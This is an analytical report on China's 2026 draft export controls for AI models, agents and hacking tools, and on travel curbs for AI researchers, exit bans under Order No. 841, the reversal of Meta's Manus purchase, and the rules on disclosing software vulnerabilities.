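Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) stresses that registering is not the same as getting a licence. The announcement mentions no approval that the company must wait for. In the interview that ifeng carried, MOFCOM's spokesman said the duty to register would show officials what companies want to export and help prevent risky exports. Companies must decide for themselves whether a technology is on the list, and can ask either ministry for help if they have trouble registering. A developer that is unsure has good reason to register anyway, because the form takes little effort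 and failing to register could look like evasion.

### Which models the draft would restrict

The 23 AI technologies concern large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The annex that defines them sets numerical limits for many of them. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), an article by Rong Zhihui for the magazine South Reviews, covers these limits in detail.

| Technology | Draft rule | Test |
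|---|---|---|
| Large model trained on core data, then offered as a service | Prohibited | Any size |
| Large model trained on important data, then offered as a service | Restricted | Any size |
| Other large models | Restricted | 10^26 operations of training compute, or 2 trillion parameters, or capability in the global top ten |
| Agents made specially or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Prohibited | Performance that meets the tests for restricted agents |
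| Other advanced agents | Restricted | Several tests, described below |
| AI that generates and mutates malicious code | Prohibited | By function |
| AI that helps to find software flaws | Restricted | By function |
| AI chip design | Restricted | Manufacturing process of 14 nanometres or finer, or advanced packaging |
| Technology for linking and running computing clusters | Restricted | More than 10,000 accelerator chips |

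The list covers a large model if it meets any one of the three tests in its row. By 荣's count, Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. This is a journalist's reading, since MOFCOM has not named any model. Token Runner read the same annex and named none because it could not confirm which models were covered.

The data rules, by contrast, apply regardless of a model's size or skill. A small model that reads hospital scans would be restricted if its training data included important data. Developers cannot always tell whether a collection contains important data, so some may not know that their model is on the list. Core data should be easier to recognise, because few chatbot companies have reason to hold them.

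#### The compute test on a real model

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a computer performs to train a model. Researchers estimate it with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a long one. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to produce a prediction and about four more to correct the model. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and the formula includes only those.

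DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. Its technical report gives 14.8 trillion training tokens. The estimate is therefore:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

That is about 3% of the limit of 10^26.

The company's later V4-Pro is much larger, with 1.6 trillion total parameters. If it activates the same share of them as V3, about 88 billion are active, and it would have needed about 190 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26, nearly 13 times as many as V3 used. It is also below the 2 trillion parameter threshold, so it probably meets neither numerical threshold.

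V4-Pro is still restricted under the ranking test, which covers any model in the global top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export. According to 荣, V4-Pro is among the ten most capable models in the world. An efficiently trained model can meet the annex's ranking test with far fewer than 10^26 operations. This matters in China because American chip controls have made developers economise on compute, and a compute limit alone would not have covered some of their best models.

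V4-Pro can still leave China without a licence because DeepSeek has already published the weights. DeepSeek would need a licence to install an equally strong model with unpublished weights on a foreign customer's servers.

The ranking test is weak because a developer can't determine in advance whether it covers a model. Two respected evaluations may rank the same model ninth and fifteenth, and a rival's release during a negotiation may push the model out of the restricted group. An unreleased model has no public ranking, so the test, read literally, would not cover one that a developer lent to a foreign evaluator before launch, even though it might be the strongest in the country. Officials would be unlikely to accept that reading, and the other two tests might apply anyway.

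#### Agents

An agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps, often using other software. Under the draft, meeting any one of three tests makes an agent technology restricted:

- **Planning.** The agent can break a task into a chain of at least 20 steps, with 80% accuracy in the breakdown and 90% success on the steps.
- **Teamwork.** At least 60 agents can work together at once, agree at least 85% of the time and take no more than twice as long as one agent.
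- **Tools.** The agent can use at least 200 outside tools, choose the right one 90% of the time and succeed 90% of the time when it combines three or more.

A separate set of tests, for fast decisions in competitive settings, covers technology only if it meets all the conditions. These include reacting within 200 milliseconds, controlling at least ten units and beating 90% of people on standard game benchmarks. 荣 thinks these tests would cover the decision engines behind some game-playing systems from NetEase and Tencent, though not the games themselves. He expects that office agents from Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu could need licences under the first set of tests if the companies transferred them or installed them abroad.

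The figures are less precise than they look, because an agent that succeeds on 90% of steps when booking travel may succeed on only half when writing software. Unless the final rules name a standard set of tasks, two honest engineers could test the same agent and disagree about whether it needs a licence.

#### Tools for attacking and defending software

The draft would prohibit the export of AI technology for generating malicious code and changing its form. Technology that uses AI to look for software flaws would need an export licence. MOFCOM's spokesman justified the ban by saying that such tools could damage infrastructure, defence and government systems, and that a terrorist or criminal group might obtain them. According to AsiaOne, American models such as Anthropic's Mythos had already worried the government about AI-assisted hacking and prompted Chinese companies to develop their own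 versions.

Treating the two differently makes sense, because defenders need to find flaws before they can fix them. But the two are hard to separate in practice, since a system that finds a flaw may have to write working attack code to prove that the flaw is real. A general chatbot may be able to do both without having been built for either, and it is unclear whether officials would treat it as a malicious-code technology or judge it only by the tests for large models. Under the stricter reading, safety tests showing that a model is good at hacking would stop its developer from exporting it.

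The same doubt applies to the software that researchers build to measure these abilities. A list of test questions is probably not a technology of this kind, but an automated system that takes a model through a complete attack might be, even if its only purpose is to find out how dangerous the model is.

### What stays free, and what gets a fast licence

According to MOFCOM, each case depends on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A person in Brazil who types a question into a Chinese chatbot gets an answer but not the model.

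| How the technology reaches foreigners | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| It is already public through an open release or a paper | No control |
| Customers use a restricted model through an API (a connection for other software), an app, a website or an online software service | No control |
| A light version of a restricted model runs on the user's own device | No control |
| The developer openly releases a restricted technology for the first time | Near-automatic licence |
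| A Chinese company runs a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | Near-automatic licence possible |
| A Chinese company builds and runs its own computing centre abroad, or has chips made there | Near-automatic licence |
| Joint research using foreign resources, or work on international standards | Near-automatic licence |
| A restricted model is installed on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |
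| The prohibited technology is not yet public | No export |

MOFCOM's phrase for the near-automatic licence means roughly "file and go". Its spokesman said exports would "basically" work this way, which leaves officials room to block an export. The licence would also give them advance notice of major releases, as the interim registration already does.

According to the business outlet Caixin (财新网), in *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), the draft exempts only models that developers have already opened, while future releases fall under the automatic licence. Anyone can therefore go on using the published weights of Kimi K3, but Moonshot would have to file before releasing an equally large successor.

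The fast licences appear to be for restricted technologies, since prohibited ones cannot be licensed. A laboratory that built a new tool for finding flaws could probably file and publish it. If it built a malicious-code generator, it could not lawfully post the code on a foreign website, even to warn other researchers.

The rules on API access have a similar gap. MOFCOM's answer exempts companies that offer "restricted" models online but does not mention prohibited models. Developers might therefore be barred from offering foreign users a model trained on core data, even online, although the draft bans such a model as a technology export and does not discuss online use. Few developers are likely to test whether online access is allowed.

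The exemption lets a foreign evaluator send questions to the strongest ordinary models in China without a technology licence. Giving the evaluator a copy of unpublished weights would normally be an export. Some safety projects could qualify for the fast licence as "joint research using foreign resources". That phrase fits a project that rents computers in Singapore better than one in which a foreign institute examines a model and the Chinese side contributes only the weights, so a developer would want to ask MOFCOM first.

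MOFCOM also promises extra help for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China proposed in 2025. The help would cover technology that members need for training, technology sharing and writing common rules. A laboratory in a member state could find it easier to obtain Chinese technology than one in a non-member state, although the spokesman said that the revision was not aimed at any country.

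### The first two registrations

DeepSeek and MiniMax registered within a week of the announcement, according to Yuyuan Tantian's post of 22 October. Neither company had replied to Reuters when *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* appeared in English. On 23 October, MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had registered the open release and overseas licensing of some of its models. The post is the only evidence that DeepSeek registered, so the evidence for MiniMax is stronger.

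"Cleared" is too strong. The English article quotes the post as saying the companies had "obtained" rights to open-source their models and license them abroad. The Chinese text does not mention approval, only that the companies completed the registration formalities and then the open release and licensing. The announcement requires only registration.

*China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that foreigners were using both companies' models long before October. The registrations show that companies can complete the new procedure quickly and that they believe they should register open releases. They are a poor guide to how MOFCOM will handle a harder case, such as a closed model for a foreign government. They also don't settle CAC's reported investigation into whether DeepSeek leaked user data, which involves a different law and regulator.

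### Arguments for and against the draft

Chinese commentary, much of it in state media, mostly supports the draft. Analysts in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) argued that China used to import most of its technology and now exports it too, so it needs to update the list regularly to protect core technologies. They expected little harm to international exchange because companies could still apply to export restricted items. In China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026), officials and experts made the same case for combining security with openness.

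Yuyuan Tantian contrasted the draft with a US rule of January 2025 that would have sorted countries into groups for access to advanced chips and some model weights. It claimed that China controls the act of exporting instead of choosing between countries. The comparison is somewhat too favorable to China, because Washington withdrew that rule within months and the help promised to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization also depends on who the partner is.

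玉渊谭天 also argued that open release lets many more people check a leading model's risks, because testing it for dangers takes far fewer chips than the tens of thousands needed to train it. That is a good reason for the fast licence for open releases, but it doesn't apply to closed models, which outsiders can test only with whatever access the company gives them.

The strongest practical objection is that future releases are uncertain. Before the draft appeared, Gradient Flow advised businesses that rely on Chinese open models to keep a second supplier ready, because the next version might arrive late or not at all. The draft makes a sudden stop less likely, but the advice still holds as long as MOFCOM can refuse or delay a licence. China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) warned that foreign companies could lose access to key technologies. 荣, who supports the policy, agrees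 that technology transfer will become harder.

DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) predicted that developers would face more clearly defined restrictions. The proposed restrictions are clearer than the broad entries of 2020, except on the ranking test and tools for attacking software. The Dacheng lawyers' main remaining request was for clearer instructions on applying the rules.

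Comments closed on 15 November 2026. As of 28 October, Token Runner had found no revised draft or final catalogue on MOFCOM's pages, and the announcement gives no date for either. The ministries took about six months to finish the catalogue changes they proposed in January 2025, and almost a year to finish the previous round. At a similar pace, companies would register their exports under the interim rules until some time between spring and autumn 2027.

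## Can founders, researchers and companies leave China?

Published Chinese law doesn't stop ordinary AI engineers from travelling abroad for a conference. Ministries can bar a named person from leaving over a breach of technology export rules, and staff in posts involving state secrets need approval to travel. Press reports describe wider controls, under which founders, leading researchers and some of their relatives must ask permission before any trip abroad. Companies can't always leave either. The AI agent developer Manus moved to Singapore in 2025 and Meta bought it that December, but four months later the Chinese government ordered the companies to undo the sale.

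### Reported controls on travel

#### Advice to avoid the United States

Around 1 March 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to stay away from the United States. According to a Taipei Times summary of the report, officials also discouraged trips to American allies unless they were absolutely necessary, and gave the same advice to executives in robotics and other sensitive industries. Anyone who still went had to report their plans beforehand and, on returning, tell the authorities what they had done and whom they had met.

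The officials reportedly feared that travellers would reveal confidential information about China's progress, and that a foreign government might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. They believed this had happened in 2018, when Canada arrested Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, at the request of the United States.

The warnings to AI executives about US travel were not a formal ban. GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel* reported that they came from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang, the province where Alibaba and DeepSeek are based. Developers elsewhere may have received different warnings or none.

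The Journal's report relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters asked China's State Council Information Office and the White House for comment, and neither responded immediately. As examples, the Journal said that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had declined an invitation to the Paris AI summit, and that the founder of another major start-up had cancelled a trip to the United States in 2024 after instructions from Beijing. The second example is better evidence of official control because it links the cancellation to an instruction.

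#### Passports at DeepSeek

Later in March 2025, The Information reported that DeepSeek had taken the passports of some key employees. The Verge's *DeepSeek engineers have handed in their China passports* said that the report cited three anonymous sources and that the passports were taken to stop leaks of trade secrets or even state secrets.

Nobody has confirmed whether the government or DeepSeek's own managers ordered the reported travel restrictions, according to The Decoder's *China's Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*. The number of people affected is also unknown. DeepSeek then had about 130 employees, and its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had about 200.

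China's Passport Law forbids any organisation to withhold a passport unlawfully. A company without official backing would therefore need its staff to hand over their passports willingly. Few employees would refuse an employer like DeepSeek, so the practical effect may be the same whoever gave the order.

#### Approval for staff of private companies

On 26 May 2026 Bloomberg reported that officials had gone beyond advice and now required people to get approval before travelling overseas if they did advanced AI work and officials considered them strategically important (Bloomberg Law, *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms*, 2026). The report named Alibaba and DeepSeek as examples of their employers, and its sources were again anonymous.

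Nusca (2026), in *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, noted that Chinese authorities had for years held the passports of academics, public employees and executives of state-owned companies. They have now extended the practice to people at private AI companies, including founders, researchers and executives. It is not publicly known whether officials choose people by seniority, role or something else, so an engineer might not learn that the rule applies to them until an official or a manager mentions it.

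The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* went further, reporting that companies were asking top engineers to surrender their passports. That claim needs better evidence, because Nusca's summary of the same Bloomberg report mentions only travel approvals for these engineers, and The Next Web also misdated the DeepSeek episode to 2026 instead of 2025.

#### Some families

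Bloomberg published a second report on 28 September 2026, carried by The Business Times as *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). It said that Beijing now had to approve even short trips by the spouses, children and other direct relatives of AI and chip executives whose work officials considered paramount to state security. According to the report, government agencies had recently begun to notify those affected, including well-known start-up founders, and planned to add more names over time.

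Bloomberg's sources did not know whether the requirement covered the families of everyone already under travel restrictions. Two of them said agencies had told several specialists about it, according to a summary by the Ukrainian site InternetUA. That suggests the government started with a small number of people.

An executive at a well-known AI chip company described a different situation in Sing Tao Daily's *中國收緊AI人才出境管控 涉密人員家屬出境須審批* (2026). He said that he and other staff with access to secrets had faced travel restrictions for several years, and that even trips to Hong Kong required strict approval. His wife and children could still travel, he said, and his children could apply to study abroad as usual.

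His account supports the reports that approvals exist and does not depend on Bloomberg's sources. However, his post involves state secrets, and the rules for such posts may be enough to explain his restrictions. They would not explain restrictions on a researcher at a consumer chatbot company who handles no state secrets.

None of the reports on private AI staff cites a published order, but three news organisations with their own sources have described restrictions that grew tighter over eighteen months, so some controls probably exist. The details are much less certain, especially how many people need approval and how often officials refuse it.

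### What Order No. 841 allows

Separately from these approvals, State Council rules on exit bans have applied since 15 September 2026. Article 4 gives three grounds on which officials may stop a Chinese citizen from leaving, as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026).

| Ground | Who decides | Length of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the penalty ends |
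| Unlawful acts abroad that endanger national security and interests | The relevant State Council department, or the government of the person's home province after an embassy or similar body has verified the facts | Six months to three years after the person returns |
| A breach of export control, technology trade or other rules that may endanger industrial or technological security | MOFCOM and other relevant State Council departments | No fixed term |

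#### Two conditions for a technology ban

The third ground matters most to AI developers. It requires both a breach of the rules and a possible danger to industrial or technological security.

If an engineer sends recommendation-system code to a partner in Germany without a licence, she breaks the rules on technology trade, because the export catalogue already restricts such code. Officials could probably also argue that losing the code might harm China's technological security. A colleague who presents a published paper at a conference in Berlin breaks no export rule, so MOFCOM would have no grounds under Article 4 to stop his next trip, however important his job.

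Both conditions give officials considerable discretion. The first covers "other regulations" without naming them, so a serious breach of the data rules might count. The ministry could also treat a company's failure to register an export under Announcement No. 48 as a breach by the manager responsible. The second condition requires only possible harm. The article does not require a prior conviction or fine, so the ministry that believes a breach occurred can impose the ban itself.

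An exit ban for a technology breach could also last longer than the others. Someone who acted unlawfully abroad can be banned for up to three years, but the order sets no limit for a technology breach and does not require officials to review the ban after a set period.

#### Notice and appeal

Article 6 requires the authority that makes the decision to tell the person in writing the facts, reasons and legal basis for it, and how to challenge it. The authority can withhold this notice if giving it might affect national security or a criminal investigation. Because the technology ground itself concerns a form of security, officials could often use that exception.

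Song and Guan, lawyers at Han Kun, read the order as requiring notice before a restriction takes effect, but the article sets no deadline for telling the person. A researcher could still discover the ban at the airport, where border officers may tell travellers only what the deciding authority's notice allows.

The order does not create its own appeal procedure. Under China's general rules on administrative appeals, someone who objects to a ministry's decision can usually go straight to court or ask the same ministry to reconsider it. If the ministry upholds its decision, they can still sue, or ask the State Council for a final ruling. Any of these would be difficult for a person who has not been given the reasons for the decision, and the case would end long after a conference they had planned to attend.

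#### How much of this is new?

Song and Guan trace the power to bar people on security grounds to Article 12 of the Exit and Entry Administration Law, which already let State Council departments stop citizens who might endanger national security or interests. On this view, the order mainly adds a more specific ground and a duty to give notice. In *China's new exit and entry regulation*, a note for the law firm DLA Piper, Zhou (2026) instead says the order expands the circumstances in which citizens may face a ban.

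The two views are compatible in practice. Officials could act before September 2026, but the order makes clear to them and to companies that a breach of technology rules can be sufficient grounds for action. The government presented the order in Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) as a way to standardise border administration and protect travellers' lawful rights and national security.

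Outside analysts were more worried. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore, in AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), called the government's remit wide and said outsiders would learn only from actual cases how officials use it. Dylan Loh of Nanyang Technological University saw the order as a signal that China would act against leaks. If he is right, the order could change how people behave even if MOFCOM rarely bans anyone.

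### Can a job alone justify a ban?

Song and Guan argue that officials may not legally stop a person from leaving solely because of their occupation or employer. The wording of Article 4 supports them, since both conditions concern what a person did and what harm it might cause. Yet Bloomberg reports that officials choose whom to restrict based on the importance of their work, without alleging that they have broken any rule.

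Part of the conflict disappears if the reports describe something other than an exit ban. Song and Guan, discussing public officials, distinguish an employer's approval procedure from a ban that border officers enforce. Border officers can enforce a restriction only after a competent authority has formally imposed it and notified the immigration service. Someone who travels without an employer's approval generally faces internal consequences, such as workplace discipline.

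If the same distinction applies at private companies, a DeepSeek researcher who left without permission might get through the airport and face the consequences later. Few people would take that risk. A ministry could also issue a formal ban under the older law before the flight left and withhold the reasons on security grounds. Researchers whose employers hold their passports cannot attempt the trip.

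The secrecy rules require staff in posts that handle state secrets to get approval before leaving China. Officials could apply these rules to more AI staff by classifying their posts as secret, but the rules would still not cover a founder whose company does no classified work. His approval requirement may come from his employment terms, an individual decision under the older law, or informal guidance with no published basis.

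The requirement for families is harder to justify from published law. A spouse who works as a teacher, for example, holds no AI secrets and has broken no export rule. Song and Guan note that Order No. 841 does not automatically extend restrictions on public officials to their spouses and children. Officials may instead rely on executives to cooperate. A founder who let his family travel without asking might expect to be refused permission the next time he needed to go abroad, although none of the reports describes such a case.

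The main legal problem with the passport requirement is that a person who waits in vain for permission has no written decision to challenge. The Next Web pointed to this problem when it called the requirement an exit ban in practice, applied informally and without judicial review. That description is too strong for approvals in general, because officials may grant most of them and nobody has published the numbers.

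### How Manus left China, and how the government responded

#### From Wuhan to Singapore

Manus is an AI agent that carries out tasks such as browsing the internet and writing reports. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, began in 2022 with offices in Beijing and Wuhan, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). When the product launched in March 2025, Chinese state media praised it as the country's next DeepSeek. The following month, the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a US$75 million funding round.

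That summer the company moved its headquarters and core employees to Singapore, laid off staff in China and closed its operations there. O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) describes such moves as a common way for Chinese technology companies to deal with conflicting Chinese and American rules.

Meta completed its purchase of Manus on 29 December 2025 for about US$2 billion. It promised that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would end its services in China. These promises addressed American concerns about Chinese influence but may have increased Chinese concerns, because a prominent company founded in China would have no remaining ties to the country.

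#### The review and the exit ban

On 8 January 2026, He Yadong, spokesman for China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), announced that the ministry and other departments would check whether Meta's purchase of Manus complied with the rules on export controls, technology transfers and outbound investment, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta's $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026).

By March the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) had become involved. It summoned two of Manus's founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign direct investment rules, then told them they could not leave China. Bloomberg Government's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) attributes this account to the Financial Times, which cited three people with knowledge of the matter.

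Both founders were based in Singapore. If they had stayed there, Chinese border officers could not have stopped them, though the founders may have felt unable to refuse a summons from the agency reviewing their company. The ban came six months before Order No. 841 took effect, so officials must have relied on an older power. It is not publicly known which one they used, or whether the founders received written reasons.

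#### The order to undo the sale

On 27 April the NDRC's office for the security review of foreign investment published a one-line decision that prohibited the foreign acquisition of Manus and required all parties to withdraw. The statement did not name Meta or give reasons, according to Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). Meta replied that the purchase had complied fully with the law and that it expected an appropriate resolution.

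According to O'Melveny, this was the first time China had used its foreign-investment review to order a completed deal reversed. The order referred to the Manus "project" rather than a legal entity, which the firm took as a sign that officials cared more about where the business came from than where it was registered.

Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the Associated Press that the decision mirrored American export controls, blacklists and investment restrictions. The United States does restrict its investors' dealings with Chinese AI companies. The comparison is weaker on procedure, because the NDRC reversed a sale that had already closed and did not explain why.

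#### Separation

Undoing the purchase took months. Stan (2026) reported in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* that in June Meta cut Manus off from its data systems and told staff to phase the product out, while the founders sought US$1 billion to buy the company back. A week later, The Business Times, citing The Information, reported a different plan in *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). The earlier investors HSG, ZhenFund and Tencent would take part in a US$2 billion buyback, and Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China.

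On 11 August Manus told some users that it would delete data they had generated since the day Meta bought the company, and gave them until 23 August to copy it. It attributed the deletion to "regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world" but did not identify them. User data would stay in the United States and Singapore, according to eWeek's *Manus Separates From Meta as $2 Billion AI Deal Falls Apart*.

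TechNode reported in *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) that by early September Manus was operating independently again under its founders. Reports of the separation do not establish who now owns the company, where it will be incorporated or whether Xiao and Ji may leave China.

The order also could not return the two companies to their position in December 2025. By the time they separated, Meta had put Manus's agent technology into products including Instagram, and some Manus employees had worked in Meta's Singapore offices. Meta could return the shares and cut off access to the data, but its engineers would still remember what they had learned. This may be one reason the government prefers to control people and technology before they leave China.

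### Why officials used foreign-investment review

In January MOFCOM had spoken of several other laws. O'Melveny's lawyers explain why each would have worked less well.

| Legal tool | Question for officials | Limitation in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Technology export controls | Did restricted technology leave without a licence? | Cannot change who owns a business or undo a sale |
| Data transfer rules | Did user or other data leave unlawfully? | Cannot change who owns a business or undo a sale |
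| Merger control | Does the purchase harm competition? | Slow, needs evidence of harm, and requires a published decision with reasons |
| Foreign-investment security review | Could the investment affect national security? | None of the above; officials can prohibit the deal and need not publish reasons |

Export law would also have raised difficult questions of fact. Lawyers told Caixin that some of Manus's technology, including the way it learned users' preferences, might match entries in the export catalogue, and that moving code to Singapore could have required permission. But Manus had not built its own foundation model, and the catalogue then had no entry specifically for agents. Officials would have had to show which listed technology had left China, and when. Even if they had succeeded, the result would have been fines or prosecutions, and Meta would have kept the company.

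The investment review avoided these problems. Under rules in force since 2021, the NDRC's office can require a review of a deal that the parties did not report, impose conditions on it or prohibit it. Its decisions are final under the Foreign Investment Law, so no court will examine the reasoning.

O'Melveny's explanation is an inference, because the NDRC has not said why it chose this tool. The Financial Times reported that officials were already asking the founders about foreign-investment rules in March, which is consistent with that explanation.

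A serious argument against the decision is that the review covers foreign investment in China, whereas Meta, an American company, bought Manus, a Singapore-based business that had closed its Chinese operations. The rules do cover indirect investments, and officials may have decided that Manus's technology and founders still tied it to China. If that is enough, almost any AI company with Chinese founders could fall under the review for years after it leaves. The one-line order sets no limit, so a buyer cannot know when a company no longer counts as Chinese under the review. O'Melveny suggests that buyers of important Chinese technology consider approaching the NDRC before they close a deal.

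Other companies reacted quickly. The Next Web reported that several start-ups with overseas holding companies, including Moonshot, were considering moving their legal home back to mainland China. It also reported that in late April the NDRC and other agencies had told Moonshot, StepFun, ByteDance and other leading developers to reject American capital in new funding rounds unless they had clearance. As with the travel approvals, no rule was published.

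### What the outbound investment rules add

The investment review let officials stop Meta's purchase of Manus, but it did not stop Manus from moving to Singapore five months earlier. Order No. 837, the State Council regulation on outbound investment in force since 1 July 2026, addresses such moves by letting officials review investments abroad for security risks.

Stan described the new rules as covering technology, talent and intellectual property of Chinese origin. An AI start-up's main assets are often its code and a small team, so a developer that sets up a Singapore subsidiary and gives it the company's code and researchers could face questions about all three, even if it invests little money.

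Manus would probably have attracted officials' attention earlier under these rules. A Chinese parent that funded the Singapore company and transferred its technology there would have made an investment abroad, and officials could have objected before Meta was involved. It is less clear whether the rules apply if founders resign, travel to Singapore and start a new company with American money, because they have moved talent abroad but no Chinese company has invested anything. In that case officials would probably rely on the export rules or exit controls.

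The outbound rules apply when a Chinese company expands abroad, and the foreign-investment review applies when a foreign buyer appears. A developer could satisfy the outbound rules and still face the review. For safety work, the outbound rules matter mainly to a company that wants a research office in London or Singapore where its staff could work with foreign evaluators, since visits and joint papers are not investments.

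### Meeting face to face

Founders and chief scientists are the people most likely to need approval to travel, and also the people whom organisers of international safety meetings usually want to invite. A founder can commit a company to a policy, and a chief scientist can explain why a test failed. A company that can't send them may send a policy manager, who can travel more easily but has less authority and technical knowledge.

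An invitation that arrives two weeks before a workshop may be too late. None of the reports gives a time limit for approvals, so organisers should ideally write months ahead and ask the company as well as the individual whether the trip is possible. They should also describe the event accurately, because Article 3 of Order No. 841 makes whoever issues an invitation letter responsible for its contents. The article also lets border officers ask travellers for documents and electronic data to check the purpose of a trip. A traveller who makes a false statement, such as calling a technical workshop a holiday, can be refused exit.

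Choosing a neutral venue may slightly improve the chance of permission to travel, but it would not remove the need for permission, because the approvals reported in 2026 apply to overseas travel in general. The 2025 advice concerned the United States and its allies, which include Britain, France and South Korea, the hosts of the first three international AI summits. Singapore and Switzerland are not formal American allies. Hong Kong may not be an easy alternative, given what the chip executive told Sing Tao Daily.

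Chinese participants don't have to leave the country for a meeting in mainland China, but some of the risk then moves to foreign guests. Chong mentioned the American political analyst Min Zin, whom Chinese authorities detained in Yunnan in June 2026. The US government said China was holding him improperly, while China said he was suspected of breaking Chinese law. His case has no known connection with AI, but an American laboratory's lawyers might mention it when advising staff on a trip to Shanghai.

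Foreign participants should assume that a Chinese visitor may have to report the conversation. Under the 2025 advice, travellers had to tell officials whom they had met, so a Chinese researcher may be unable to keep a promise of confidentiality. Reporting could make foreigners more guarded, but it could also give Chinese officials a warning about a dangerous model that they would not otherwise have heard. Organisers can reduce misunderstandings by agreeing beforehand on what participants may repeat.

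Song and Guan recommend that Chinese companies decide before each trip what a traveller may discuss, check whether the material is controlled, and keep a record of the review. They warn that a conversation, a laptop or remote access could amount to a transfer of controlled technology. Clear limits could help a careful engineer speak more freely about approved subjects.

Video calls require no exit approval and work well enough for discussing a finished paper, though the rules on secrets, data and technology still apply. Li, a scholar at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, argued in CNA's *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) that the "tacit layer" of knowledge stops spreading when people stop moving between countries. People learn this kind of knowledge by working together and seldom write it down. An example is how to tell a real safety failure from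 a badly designed test.

Li expected that elite researchers and founders would still have the connections and resources to cross borders, but that students, mid-career engineers and new entrepreneurs would find it harder. The reported Chinese controls instead restrict the elite first. According to InternetUA's summary of its report, Bloomberg suggested that ambitious specialists may now have to choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers. If many choose to leave, the controls will keep today's leading researchers at home while pushing some of their successors abroad. Nusca quoted Damien Ma, the director of Carnegie China, as saying that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent.

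## Which kinds of safety information can cross the border?

A Chinese developer can send foreigners a published safety paper or a model's overall test scores without asking permission. It has to go through a formal procedure to send raw logs of misuse or a copy of a strong unreleased model. The hardest cases are findings about dangerous abilities and reports of serious incidents, because no published rule clearly permits or prohibits sharing them, and it is often unclear which office could give a company an answer.

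Two sets of cybersecurity rules complicate those hard cases. One covers flaws in software and the other covers incidents.

### The 2021 rules on software flaws

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a product that an attacker can exploit. In July 2021, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the police ministry and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) jointly issued provisions on vulnerabilities, which have been in force since that September. They apply to makers of hardware and software, companies that run networks, and anyone who looks for, collects or publishes vulnerabilities (Duan and Xie, 2021, *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*).

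A maker that learns of a flaw in its product must check it immediately, fix it promptly, warn users and file a report with MIIT within two days. The report names the product and version and describes the flaw's technical features, harm and reach, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. Yin and colleagues apply the two-day deadline to network operators as well, while Duan and Xie list it only for makers. This difference hardly matters to a chatbot developer, which both makes software and runs a service.

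People who find flaws face different limits:

- They may not publish a flaw before the maker has dealt with it. If they think early publication is necessary, they must assess the flaw jointly with the maker and report to MIIT and the police ministry, which decide.
- When they do publish, they must include a fix or a precaution.
- They may not publish or supply tools made specifically for attacks.
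- They may not give an undisclosed flaw to any foreign organisation or person except the product's maker.

A researcher in Shanghai who finds a flaw in Google's Chrome browser may therefore tell Google, but may not tell a German institute that uses Chrome until the flaw is public.

The fines are small next to those in the data laws. A maker that refuses to correct a breach pays RMB 50,000 to 500,000, and an organisation that mishandles flaws it has found pays RMB 10,000 to 100,000, though officials can also close its website or revoke its licence. MIIT has also applied pressure by suspending a partnership, as it did with Alibaba Cloud in December 2021. The company's staff had found a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging tool, and reported it to the tool's American maker, which the provisions allow, but not to MIIT. Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, read the episode as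 a sign that researchers must report flaws in other companies' code as well.

Critics object mainly to what happens after a flaw is reported. Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs a Washington think tank, called the two-day deadline "the most troubling part of the law" in The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*. MIIT passes reports to the police ministry and the national emergency-response team. Cary and Del Rosso found that the team's partners include an office of the Ministry of State Security, so the intelligence service can see unpatched flaws. They also cite a 2022 Microsoft report that called the rules a "likely" cause of a rise in Chinese hackers' use of unknown flaws, but they caution that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend.

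The deadline affects what safety information foreigners will share with a Chinese developer. A foreign laboratory that reports a flaw in the developer's software should assume that Chinese officials will have the details two days later.

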